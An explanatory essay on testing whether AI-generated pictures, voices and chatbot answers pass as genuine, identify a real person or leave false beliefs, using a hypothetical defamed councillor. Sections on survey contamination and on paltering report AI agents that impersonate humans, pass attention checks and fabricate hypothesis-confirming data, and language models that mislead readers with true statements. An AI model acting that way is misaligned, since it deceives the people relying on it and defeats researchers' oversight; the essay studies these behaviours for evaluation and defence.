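In most of these experiments, people see one item at a time and judge whether it is real, which researchers call a yes/no design. In a paired-choice design, people see a real item and a generated one together and pick the generated one. A tendency to answer "real" can't affect the score, because exactly one of the two items is generated.

Pairs are also easier to judge than single items. In theory, an unbiased viewer with a d' of 0.66 gets 63% right with single items and 68% with pairs, because the second item provides more information. Anyone who compares raw percentages from a single-item experiment and a paired one could mistake this gap for a difference between generators.

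The test design depends on the standard. A paired choice suits a literal reading of "indistinguishable" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. On a looser reading, the forgery only has to pass for genuine by itself, so single items are suitable. A paired choice would be artificial in the councillor's case because nobody in the local group sees his picture next to a real photograph of a similar scene.

Both designs tell people that some items are fake, a possibility they may not consider in ordinary life. An unprompted design avoids this. An evaluator could put the councillor's picture in a mock news feed and ask residents what they saw and how they think the picture was made, without mentioning AI. A second group would see a genuine photograph in the same place, to show how often people raise doubts about real pictures.

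The open question comes closest to what most standards are about, but it requires many participants. It gives away the purpose of the study, so each person can answer it properly only once, whereas Kramer and colleagues got about 100 answers from each participant. Some people will also have had doubts and not mentioned them, so silence doesn't show that a person was fooled. A reasonable compromise is to ask the open question first, then ask directly, and report the two results separately.

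Lavan and colleagues used a similar order for a different purpose. Their first group of listeners rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before learning that some of the voices were AI-generated. If the researchers had also asked these listeners who or what they thought they were hearing, they could have measured how authentic the voices seemed without prompting.

### Warnings, mixtures and hand-picked fakes

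Telling people what to look for may change their bias more than their sensitivity. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received advice on spotting fakes caught more of them but also got more real faces wrong, apparently because they called more images fake overall. The hit rate alone would have made the advice look successful. Other preparation seems to do little. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly.

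The share of fakes in a test can also affect the results. Most tests use equal numbers of real and generated items, and participants may guess this and split their answers evenly. Fakes may be much rarer outside the laboratory. Suppose 50 of 1,000 celebrity pictures are fake, and viewers make errors at the rates in Kramer and colleagues' third experiment. They would identify 28 of the fakes and mislabel 361 real photographs as fake. People who knew that fakes were rare would probably label fewer pictures as fake, so an evaluator can't apply the laboratory rates to a news feed without testing a more realistic mixture.

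Even judgments of the real items depend on what else is in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in three tests. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other voices were generic AI voices, 62% when the others were convincing clones, and 72% when both kinds were present. Obvious fakes seem to make everything else sound more real. Kramer and colleagues included four visibly distorted faces in each test as an attention check, and warned participants that a few images would be obviously computer-generated. This might have contributed to participants' tendency to answer "real", although four faces in a hundred may be too few to matter.

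Researchers also decide which fakes go into the test. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people played a total of 233 rounds of a web game, with 20 pictures in each round. The real pictures came from a public dataset. To make the fakes, Pavão gave the descriptions of those pictures to Midjourney, an image generator, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Players were right 54% of the time.

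That accuracy is low, but the paper's title claims more than its data support. Players correctly labelled 51.8% of the fakes and 55.8% of the real pictures, which gives a d' of about 0.19. Overall accuracy was about four standard errors above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for repeat players. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so the average depends heavily on which pictures Pavão chose.

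Pavão admits the selection and defends it by arguing that people who post fakes also choose their best attempts. This is a good defence for measuring what a patient forger could achieve, but a claim about what the generator usually produces would need a random sample of its outputs. In a much larger Microsoft experiment, reported in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

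The forger has already chosen the councillor's picture, so selection isn't a problem, and an evaluator needs to test that one picture against suitable real ones. To assess the image generator that made it, the evaluator should report results for both a random sample of its images and the best of, say, ten attempts, because an ordinary user can easily make ten.

### Recent results for video

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better recent tests of whether people can tell AI-generated video from real footage. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. Half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The researchers matched each AI clip to real footage of the same topic, and no participant saw both.

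Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average sensitivity (d') of 0.66 and almost no bias (c = 0.02). Examiner A was about twice as sensitive but no more accurate, because A's strong bias led to more errors. Participants estimated their own accuracy fairly well, with an average confidence of 64% in each answer, but they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points.

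The clips had no sound, so the result doesn't cover mismatched lip movements or odd voices, which might reveal that a video is AI-generated. The researchers had also screened the AI clips for realism. Clips from newer generators may be harder to detect.

An average over several kinds of video can hide large differences between them. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged whether 36 silent clips were real or generated, and they were right 60% of the time. They correctly identified 79% of the clips that a program had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 had generated from a written description. Designers had picked the best of several attempts for each clip. Because each method used different software, the difference may be due to the programs as much as the methods.

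In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers leaned slightly towards calling clips real. On average, they called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-made, so they gave that answer for fewer than half of the clips overall. This gives a response bias (c) of about 0.09. The paper concludes that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic, which these averages don't support.

### Recent results for speech

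*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment on speech, an online game that collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing signs of synthesis but have grown suspicious of real speech.

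Signal detection theory suggests that the players became worse at telling fake media from real, as well as readier to answer "fake". The pooled percentages give a sensitivity (d') of 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026, while the response criterion (c) moved from about 0 to −0.10. If the players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes. With the sensitivity of 2021 and the false-alarm rate of 2026, they would have caught about 80%. Sensitivity probably fell because the fakes had improved.

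Neither change necessarily holds for the public. Anyone could play, the recordings differed between the two games, and the game presented the harder systems more often. It also revealed the right answer after each clip, and players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

The average includes many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which gives a d' of about 0.65, close to the figure for video in Xue and colleagues' experiment. The clones that Lavan and colleagues tested were even harder to detect. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), accuracy in many studies of voice clones is between 60% and 80%, but in one it was only 16% for recordings that mix real and fake speech. These figures don't measure whether a clone sounds like the person it imitates.

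Small experiments can give more extreme results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam phone messages to 22 people and reported an accuracy of 37.5%, well below chance. They also reported a d' of about zero, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. Even an unbiased listener who was right 37.5% of the time would have a d' of about −0.64. The messages used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so one human who happened to sound robotic could skew the results, and adding more listeners would not correct this.

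### Careless participants and AI respondents

People who click at random make fakes look more convincing than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attentive viewers identify 80% of the fakes and mistake 20% of the real pictures for fakes, for a d' of 1.68. If a fifth of the panel answers at random, the rates become 74% and 26%, and d' drops to 1.29. In an equivalence test, this noise can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the fakes are indistinguishable from real pictures. Researchers therefore can't assume, as they usually do, that careless answers make a study conservative. That assumption fits an ordinary significance test, where noise makes a difference harder to find.

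Researchers try to exclude careless participants with attention checks. In their first experiment, Kramer and colleagues excluded 27 of 140 people for misjudging at least one attention-check image, such as a badly distorted face. This check is slightly circular, because someone who pays attention but trusts every picture would fail it too. Lavan and colleagues used a better check, in which a recorded voice told listeners which number to select. This shows that someone is listening without testing whether they can spot a fake.

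An AI system could pass both kinds of check. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys. The program adopts a persona with an age, income and education, keeps track of its earlier answers, imitates human mouse movements and types with occasional mistakes. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

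The program would ruin a test of apparent authenticity because its answers are based on written descriptions of pictures. It has a language model describe each image, and it turns a video into a transcript and descriptions of stills taken every three seconds. Its answer about the councillor's picture would therefore reflect what the model put in its description. Adding such answers to a panel could raise or lower d', depending on how well the model detects fakes. Westwood also found that the program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it.

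Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks its members' devices and history. They also want researchers to distinguish programs that act alone from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One member of the group works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

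Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool.

The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to members of seven platforms. Some of the tests were useless because many of the people failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch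 Connect and 41.0% on the platform that includes Mechanical Turk.

Kramer et al., Lavan et al. and Bhatti et al. all recruited from Prolific, and Xue et al. from CloudResearch Connect, so contamination probably didn't drive their results. Some of those who failed may also have been people who pasted in text from elsewhere, which seems common for written answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

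The most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests checked for typing that was too fast or too regular, or for suspicious pasting. It caught every commercial agent with simple instructions and none of the people tested in person. Most authenticity tests require only clicks, so a researcher would have to add a typed question, such as what made a picture look fake. Other effective tests hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read, or asked questions that are easy for an AI and very hard for a person. Researchers need to vary these checks, because an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance escaped detection, although it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

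A supervised group is the most reliable safeguard. An evaluator could show the same pictures to a few dozen people in person and compare their d' with the online panel's. For the councillor, the evaluator could recruit residents by post or at the town library, which would also provide a better reference audience than a national platform. The evaluator should set the rules for excluding respondents in advance and report d' with and without those respondents, because removing a tenth of a panel could easily decide whether a picture passes an equivalence test.

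## Testing whether a real person can be recognised

A picture that nobody mistakes for a photograph can still identify someone, as a newspaper cartoon of the councillor would, so evaluators need to test identifiability separately. They can ask people who the picture shows, or use a face-matching program to score how closely the face resembles the councillor's. The two methods often give different results, and either can mislead an evaluator who forgets how many people look alike.

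### Naming, matching and rating a face

Researchers use three main tasks. In a naming task, people see the picture and say who, if anyone, it shows. In a matching task, they see the picture beside a real photograph and say whether both show the same person. In a rating task, they score how alike the two faces are.

Asking people to name the person in the picture is closest to what happens in the councillor's local group, where nobody supplies a reference photograph. Only people who already know him can do this. Some will know his face but forget his name, so "the man who runs the planning committee" should count as a correct answer. Strangers can do a matching task, but a stranger who correctly matches the picture to his official portrait might not have recognised him if they had seen the picture online without the portrait.

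Similarity ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't measure whether participants think two faces belong to the same person. The councillor's brother might score 4 out of 5 without anybody confusing the two men. People can also recognise a friend who has lost weight while seeing that the face has changed. To turn ratings into an identification rate, a researcher also has to ask some participants whether the faces belong to the same person and find the rating at which most say yes.

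*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan et al., 2026) used ratings to study whether image generators have learned the faces of people named in prompts. For each of 100 celebrities, online workers saw the name and a real photograph and said whether they recognised the person. They then rated a generated image from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person). Each survey also included a hidden pair of real photographs of one person, and the researchers discarded the two surveys, out of 38, in which the worker rated this pair below 4. This is a good check, but it can't catch a worker who gives everything a 5. A second hidden pair, showing two different people who look alike, would catch such a worker.

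### Why friends and strangers give different answers

Someone who knows the councillor has seen his face from many angles and in many moods, and has learned how much it varies. A stranger has only the pictures on the screen, so a haircut or different lighting can make the councillor look like a different person. In *Face Familiarity and Similarity*, Kramer, Jones and Fitousi tested 192 people and found that the more familiar participants were with a celebrity, the more alike they judged two photographs of that celebrity to be.

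Familiarity can also make people stricter about what counts as a likeness. In *Coincidental Generation*, Suchow and Gürkan (2023) observe that a portrait may convince someone who knows the sitter moderately well but not someone who knows them better. If the generator got the councillor's face slightly wrong, his wife might see at once that it was another man, while residents who had only seen him from a distance at two council meetings would name him. Recognition could then be highest among people who know him a little. This is an observation, not an experimental result, but an evaluator can test it by asking participants how well they know him. The results should be reported separately for each level of familiarity, because a single average would depend mostly on how many people from each group took part.

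### Acquaintances, look-alikes and a control

A sound test of the councillor's picture could start by recruiting residents without mentioning him. The evaluator replaces the cash with a sheet of paper, since the test only asks residents who the man is and showing the cash would needlessly spread the accusation. Each resident sees one of three pictures, chosen at random, and says who it shows. The first has the disputed face, the second has the same scene with a look-alike's face (a foil), and the third is a genuine photograph of the councillor in a similar setting. At the end, everyone sees his official portrait, and anyone who knows who he is counts as an acquaintance.

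In an invented example, each group contains 100 acquaintances. In their separate groups, 72 people name the councillor when shown the disputed face, 18 when shown the foil and 90 when shown the genuine photograph. The net rate is 54 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42 to 66. The result for the genuine photograph is useful because it shows that not everyone names him even from a real picture.

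Whether to subtract the 18 depends on the standard. Those people may have named him because a middle-aged man in a suit outside the town hall made them think of the council. Their answers count as errors under a rule about likeness, but under defamation law a picture could still identify him if the building in the background makes readers think of him.

The foil has to resemble the councillor, or the net rate will include everything that distinguishes him from a random stranger. Researchers who study eyewitnesses have a lot of practice at this, because a police line-up is fair only if its innocent members are plausible choices. For *Lineup fairness*, four research assistants each picked 20 mugshots resembling a perpetrator, and the researchers drew five at random from the resulting pool. A common check is to ask people who never saw the crime to choose a member from a description, and then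 calculate the line-up's effective size:

E′ = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²)

where each p is one member's share of the choices. If all six attract equal shares, E′ is 6. If one attracts half the choices and the others a tenth each, it is 1 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 3.3, so the line-up works as though it had little more than three members. The line-ups that *Lineup fairness* built from look-alikes of the suspect scored between 3.27 and 5.16.

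Poor foils make an innocent person stand out. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* found that witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often than chance when the other lineup members looked unlike him. Even the best foil in a small pool may be a poor match. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* chose look-alikes by having people rate faces from 0 to 100 for similarity to the perpetrator, and the average ratings ran only from about 17 to 35. An image generator makes it easier to find good foils, since an evaluator can produce hundreds of faces that fit the councillor's description and have a panel pick the closest. But a face that is too similar doesn't work as a foil, because it is effectively another picture of the councillor.

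### How a program compares faces

A face-matching program first finds the face, then rotates and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the adjusted image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the face in an abstract space. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people, so that embeddings of the same person end up close together. ArcFace, the program Alper and colleagues used, produces 512 numbers per face.

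To compare two embeddings, a and b, programs usually calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. With only two numbers per face, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.

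Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the program declares that two faces match. The score isn't a probability, so 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a match. Each threshold has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate. Both rates depend on the faces used to measure them, so a threshold tuned on adult celebrities may work badly for children.

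### Searching a large gallery

To test the disputed picture, an evaluator can compare it with photographs of the councillor alone. An investigator who doesn't know who is in a picture has to search a gallery of many faces, which gives chance many more opportunities. If the false match rate is f and the gallery holds N other people, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

assuming the comparisons are independent. At a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million faces, this is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

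| Faces in the gallery | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | False match rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (a town council) | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 70,000 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% |

To keep the risk at 1% with a million faces, the false match rate would have to be about one in 100 million, and a threshold that strict would miss more genuine matches. The table is only a guide, because real comparisons aren't fully independent. Galleries contain relatives, and some faces resemble many others.

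Mai and colleagues describe a case where this could matter. Police find an AI-generated intimate image on someone's device in a place where possessing such images of real people is illegal, but nobody knows whether the person shown is real. Searching a national database could easily produce a match even for a fictional face. The match would give investigators someone to ask about, but it wouldn't show that the image depicts that person.

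The same arithmetic weakens one finding by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024). They compared six collections of synthetic faces with the real photographs used to train the generators, to see whether the generators had copied real people. They were surprised that almost every synthetic image matched a real one at a threshold whose false match rate was 1 in 10,000 on a standard benchmark. But three of the collections came from generators trained on a set of 70,000 photographs. At that rate, even if the generator had copied nobody, each synthetic face would have seven chance matches on average, and 99.9% of the faces would have at least one.

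Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also examined the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each collection. They rejected pairs showing children, whom both programs and people find hard to tell apart, pairs whose synthetic image contained no face, and pairs that human observers found unconvincing. Several observers agreed unanimously on each published example. This is better evidence than the scores alone, and some of the pairs may well be copies. But the observers saw only the most similar pairs out of an enormous number, and some unrelated people do look the same. A fairer test would also include the closest matches between the training photographs and real people who weren't in them, without telling the observers which pairs were which.

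In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used that kind of comparison in an automated test. Their software generates portraits of people with rare genetic diseases, and they wanted to check whether the portraits revealed the patients in the training photographs. They held back 957 photographs of 661 patients and trained a generator on photographs of the others. For each held-back photograph, they found the most similar training photograph of someone with the same disease, then set the similarity threshold so that 1% of the held-back photographs counted as matches. These matches were coincidences, because the two photographs showed different patients. At the same threshold, 0.13% to 0.17% of 4,746 synthetic faces matched a training photograph, depending on which of three recognition programs scored them. Gallery size does not distort the comparison, because the synthetic and real faces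 go through the same search.

The thresholds were similarities of about 0.68, 0.69 and 0.50 for the three programs, so a score of 0.6 would count as a match only in the third. A similarity score therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the program and reports its error rates.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better recognition program might find more matches. Their figures may also be low because synthetic faces as a group sat apart from real ones in all three programs' embeddings. Some portraits may therefore have scored low against every real photograph, including one of a patient whose parents would have recognised the portrait. Showing the portraits to relatives would test this, but it would be a lot to ask of them.

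Synthetic faces can also carry traces of the generator's training data that don't identify anyone. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, correctly determined which of seven collections of real photographs had been used to generate a set of synthetic faces in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 14% for guessing. This is a privacy problem for whoever assembled the collection, but a viewer couldn't recognise a person from these traces.

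### Where people and programs disagree

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *If I Change Your Eyes, Are You Still You?*, studied when people start to see a particular person in an altered face. In their study, 102 people judged 162 manipulated faces. The eyes were the strongest cue, and people began to see the target once a face combined the target's eyes with one other feature. The results of face-matching programs differed most from people's judgements at exactly this point, because the programs failed to match the face to the target people saw in it.

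Disagreement here is a problem for a platform, because a filter based on similarity scores could pass faces in which viewers recognise someone. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these faces but also produce more false matches. Mai and colleagues note that Kang and colleagues made their faces without deep learning, so the exact point may differ for current deepfakes.

Engineers can also create this disagreement deliberately. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs so that recognition programs fail to identify the person but human viewers still can. The technique is meant to protect people from automated surveillance, but someone could also use it to get a fake of the councillor past a filter.

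Programs can also overestimate resemblance. Some generators take a recognition program's embedding as their instruction for whose face to draw. Scoring the result with a similar program partly checks whether the generator followed that instruction, so the score may be high even if the councillor's friends see no resemblance.

Across a wider range of faces, similarity scores agree moderately with human judgments. In Alper and colleagues' survey, the correlation between the scores and people's ratings was 0.56, so the scores accounted for about 31% of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each celebrity had only nine ratings. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino ones, 0.44 for Black ones and 0.36 for Asian ones. If each group contained 25 people, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.49 to 0.88 for White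 celebrities and from −0.04 to 0.66 for Asian ones, so we can't tell from this survey how large the gap is. The direction is believable because recognition programs have long worked less well for some racial groups.

Agreement between people and programs also depends on which ones an evaluator compares. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs with the judgments of 4,000 people. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people and programs mostly agreed about which faces were similar, and people good at recognising faces agreed with the programs at least 15% more often. The programs often disagreed with one another.

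If half the town mistakes a stranger in a picture for a councillor, the picture harms the councillor, even if a program correctly reports that the face isn't his. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, suggests that a large part of the population isn't very good at recognising faces if AI is the benchmark. That may be a fair conclusion about eyewitnesses, who are supposed to identify the right person, but the harm to the councillor depends on whom people think they see.

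### Bodies, tattoos and captions

Viewers recognise people by more than the face, and they may not know it. *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* used recognition programs to select photographs in which the face gave almost no clue to identity. People who saw only the face did little better than chance, while people who saw everything except the face did as well as those who saw the whole person. Yet participants said they had relied heavily on facial features. Asking residents how they recognised the councillor is therefore unreliable. It would be better to hide his face, his body or the background from different groups and see which of these lowers recognition.

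Forensic examiners can identify people by tattoos, skin marks, and the patterns of veins and knuckle creases on their hands. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images, or whether they remain reliable there. A generator might move a mole or invent one. Even if it copied the councillor's vein pattern perfectly, perhaps only an examiner could identify him by it. His neighbours have never studied his hands, but they might well recognise his tattoo or the yellow coat he wears to every meeting.

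Captions can affect recognition more than any of these. Suppose the evaluator repeats the earlier experiment and adds the caption "A member of the planning committee" for half the residents. The invented percentages below are the shares of acquaintances who name the councillor.

| | No caption | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed face | 72% | 86% |
| Look-alike's face | 18% | 55% |

The caption adds 14 points for the disputed face and 37 for the look-alike. It narrows the people viewers consider from everyone they know to the nine committee members, so a much weaker resemblance is enough. A face-matching program could correctly determine that the look-alike's picture is not of the councillor, even though more than half of his acquaintances think it is. If the caption gave his name, people who had never seen him would also answer correctly, and the test would mostly measure whether they had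 read the caption.

The name in the prompt also affects what the generator produces. Alper and colleagues used four image models to generate pictures of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, and of invented people with similar names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model has learned someone's face, its pictures of that person tend to resemble one another, whereas an unknown name produces a different plausible stranger each time. By measuring this resemblance and comparing the faces with those produced for other names, the researchers could tell real names from invented ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, without any photograph of the person. The method barely worked for the least famous tenth of the real names.

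A town councillor is probably less famous than most of these people. Someone who typed only his name into an image generator would probably get a stranger's face, though a caption could still make the image an accusation against him. To get his actual face, they would have to give the generator a photograph of him.

### Cloned voices

Listeners can name, match or rate a voice in the same ways. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. As with pictures, an evaluator should ask about identity and authenticity separately.

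The 80% is easier to interpret alongside how often listeners match two genuine recordings of one speaker and how often they wrongly match two speakers who sound alike. The sound-alikes should share the speaker's sex, approximate age and accent. Everyone should read the same sentences, because otherwise listeners may recognise the councillor by his favourite phrases. Those phrases would help identify him in a real hoax, so an evaluator might add a version of the test that includes them, as with the caption.

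Programs compare voices much as they compare faces, by converting each recording into an embedding and applying a threshold to the similarity score. Large galleries produce chance matches for voices too. A bad phone line or a cold can also change the score, but may not affect human listeners in the same way.

Expectations probably matter even more for voices than for faces. A parent who answers a call that begins "Mum, it's me" has only a few possible callers in mind, so testing whether she can pick out the clone from ten sound-alikes would underestimate how convincing the call is.

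### Accidental resemblance

A generated face can resemble a real person whom nobody meant to depict. Suchow and Gürkan call this coincidental generation when the person wasn't in the generator's training data and the resemblance is close enough to cause confusion. They argue that it happens with every synthetic portrait if you count everyone who has ever lived or will live.

Their argument treats each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways in which people perceive faces to differ. If N people are spread evenly through a space with D dimensions and a total volume of 1, the distance from a new face to the nearest real one is roughly

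r ≈ (1/N)^(1/D).

Suchow and Gürkan cite estimates that human face perception has between 7 and 12 dimensions. With 10 dimensions and their figure of 7.8 billion living people, r is about 0.10. With 100 dimensions it would be about 0.80, so a new face would have no close neighbour even among billions of people. People sometimes mistake a stranger for a friend, which also suggests that the number of dimensions is small.

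The conclusion requires one more step. The nearest face has to be so close that viewers would confuse the two, which Suchow and Gürkan write as

d̄′ × r < c

where d̄′ converts distances into units of how well an average viewer tells faces apart, and c is the distance below which a likeness is too close. They estimate N and D but give no value for d̄′ or c, so they haven't shown that the inequality holds. Substituting r and rearranging gives (d̄′/c)ᴰ < N, which means roughly that there must be fewer distinguishable faces than people. That could be true, but it isn't certain even if N is 200 billion, their estimate of how many people will ever have lived. With 10 dimensions, the inequality would fail if viewers could distinguish 14 steps along each one, since 14¹⁰ is about 289 billion.

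The evidence on dimensions is also indirect, because it comes from judgments of similarity rather than recognition. *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation*, which Suchow and Gürkan cite, found that people's similarity judgments rely on 8 to 12 features, but that these features don't capture everything people perceive in a face. Some of the missing features relate to emotion and may not help with identity, but recognising one's own brother could still draw on more dimensions than judging how alike two strangers are.

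Suchow and Gürkan also ran 1,000 synthetic portraits through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial recognition service, which identified 144 of them as celebrities. They say the service recognises about 8 million people. With a gallery that large, a false match rate of about one in 50 million would be enough to produce 144 matches, so the number of matches reflects the size of the gallery more than how closely the portraits resembled anyone. In 15% of the matches, the service was more confident about the synthetic face than about a real photograph of the celebrity. Those synthetic faces would be good candidates to show to people, but Suchow and Gürkan didn't test human viewers.

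Even if a synthetic model looks exactly like a real person, only viewers who know that person can recognise them. Suchow and Gürkan cite research showing that people know about 5,000 faces on average, or one living person in every 1.6 million. If a person's acquaintances were spread evenly around the world, an advert showing their double would need an audience of 1.6 million to reach one of them on average. A large campaign could reach several, and a picture posted in the person's home town would need a much smaller audience.

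### How similar is similar enough

Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, list how closely an intimate image must resemble a real person as an open research problem. They say the answer depends partly on how the image was made. A face swap may contain the victim's real likeness because of how it is produced, whereas a fully synthetic image may reproduce only part of a face. Knowing the method therefore helps an investigator, but a face swap can also be so poor that nobody recognises the victim.

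Suchow and Gürkan describe a range of standards for deciding whether a picture is a likeness. The loosest requires at least one viewer to accept it as one, and the strictest requires the person who knows the subject best to do so. They suggest that where privacy is critical, no viewer should mistake a synthetic face for the real person, but in less sensitive settings it may be enough that a typical viewer wouldn't.

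An evaluator can't choose between these standards by experiment, but can give legislators a more useful scale than a similarity score. In the invented experiment without captions, 18% of acquaintances named the councillor when they saw a look-alike, 72% when they saw the disputed face and 90% when they saw a genuine photograph. The disputed face is (72 − 18) / (90 − 18), or 75%, of the way from a look-alike to a real photograph of him. An inattentive panel would lower both the 72 and the 90, so the percentage should vary less than the raw recognition rate. The percentage still depends on how good the look-alike is, so the evaluator should publish the look-alike image, or at least its ratings.

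A legislature could then set the required percentage according to the harm. It might reasonably require much less similarity for an intimate image than for an advert, because the victim of an intimate fake can suffer if just one colleague recognises her.

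## Testing whether words or a conversation leave a false belief

An AI system can also accuse the councillor in words. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether he has ever been in trouble over planning decisions, and it answers: "In March, police interviewed him about payments from a developer. He left the planning committee a week later." Most readers would conclude that he took the money. In fact, he had reported the payments, and he left the committee because his term had ended. Fact-checking the answer sentence by sentence would find no errors, because both sentences are true.

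Paltering means misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classes it as one of four kinds of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards the truth. The paper tests language models on a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants, among other data, and finds more paltering when models reason step by step before answering. Such a benchmark can estimate how often a model palters, but finding out what readers conclude requires an experiment on readers.

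### Running a belief test

An evaluator can randomly assign people to three groups. The first reads the chatbot's answer, the second reads a version that includes the missing facts, and the third reads nothing. Everyone then answers a question whose answer the evaluator knows, such as whether the police suspected the councillor of taking money. The options should include "Impossible to say", because that is the right answer for anyone who has seen no evidence.

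In an invented example, 61% of the first group say that the police suspected the councillor, compared with 9% of the second and 20% of the third. The chatbot's answer raised the false belief by 41 percentage points compared with no answer, and this net rate is the better measure of the harm to the councillor. The belief was also 52 points higher than with a complete answer, and the developer can use this second net rate to see how much the missing facts matter.

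The evaluator should also ask people to rate how sure they are. Paying for accuracy encourages effort but can distort these ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people who checked computer programs $9 for a correct judgment with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 for a correct judgment and $2 for a wrong one, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone who is 60% sure would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1) but $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities.

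A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by making honesty the most profitable strategy. One such rule pays

1 − (x − p)²

dollars, where p is the probability someone gives to a statement and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A person who really thinks the statement is 60% likely to be true earns most on average by answering 0.6.

Repeating the test after a delay, perhaps two weeks, would show whether the false belief lasts. It is better to question different people each time, because answering once may fix the belief in someone's memory or prompt them to look up the facts. The delay creates an ethical problem. Debriefing people immediately would ruin the second measurement, but waiting would leave them believing a false accusation against a real man. An evaluator can use an invented councillor instead, though this makes the test less realistic.

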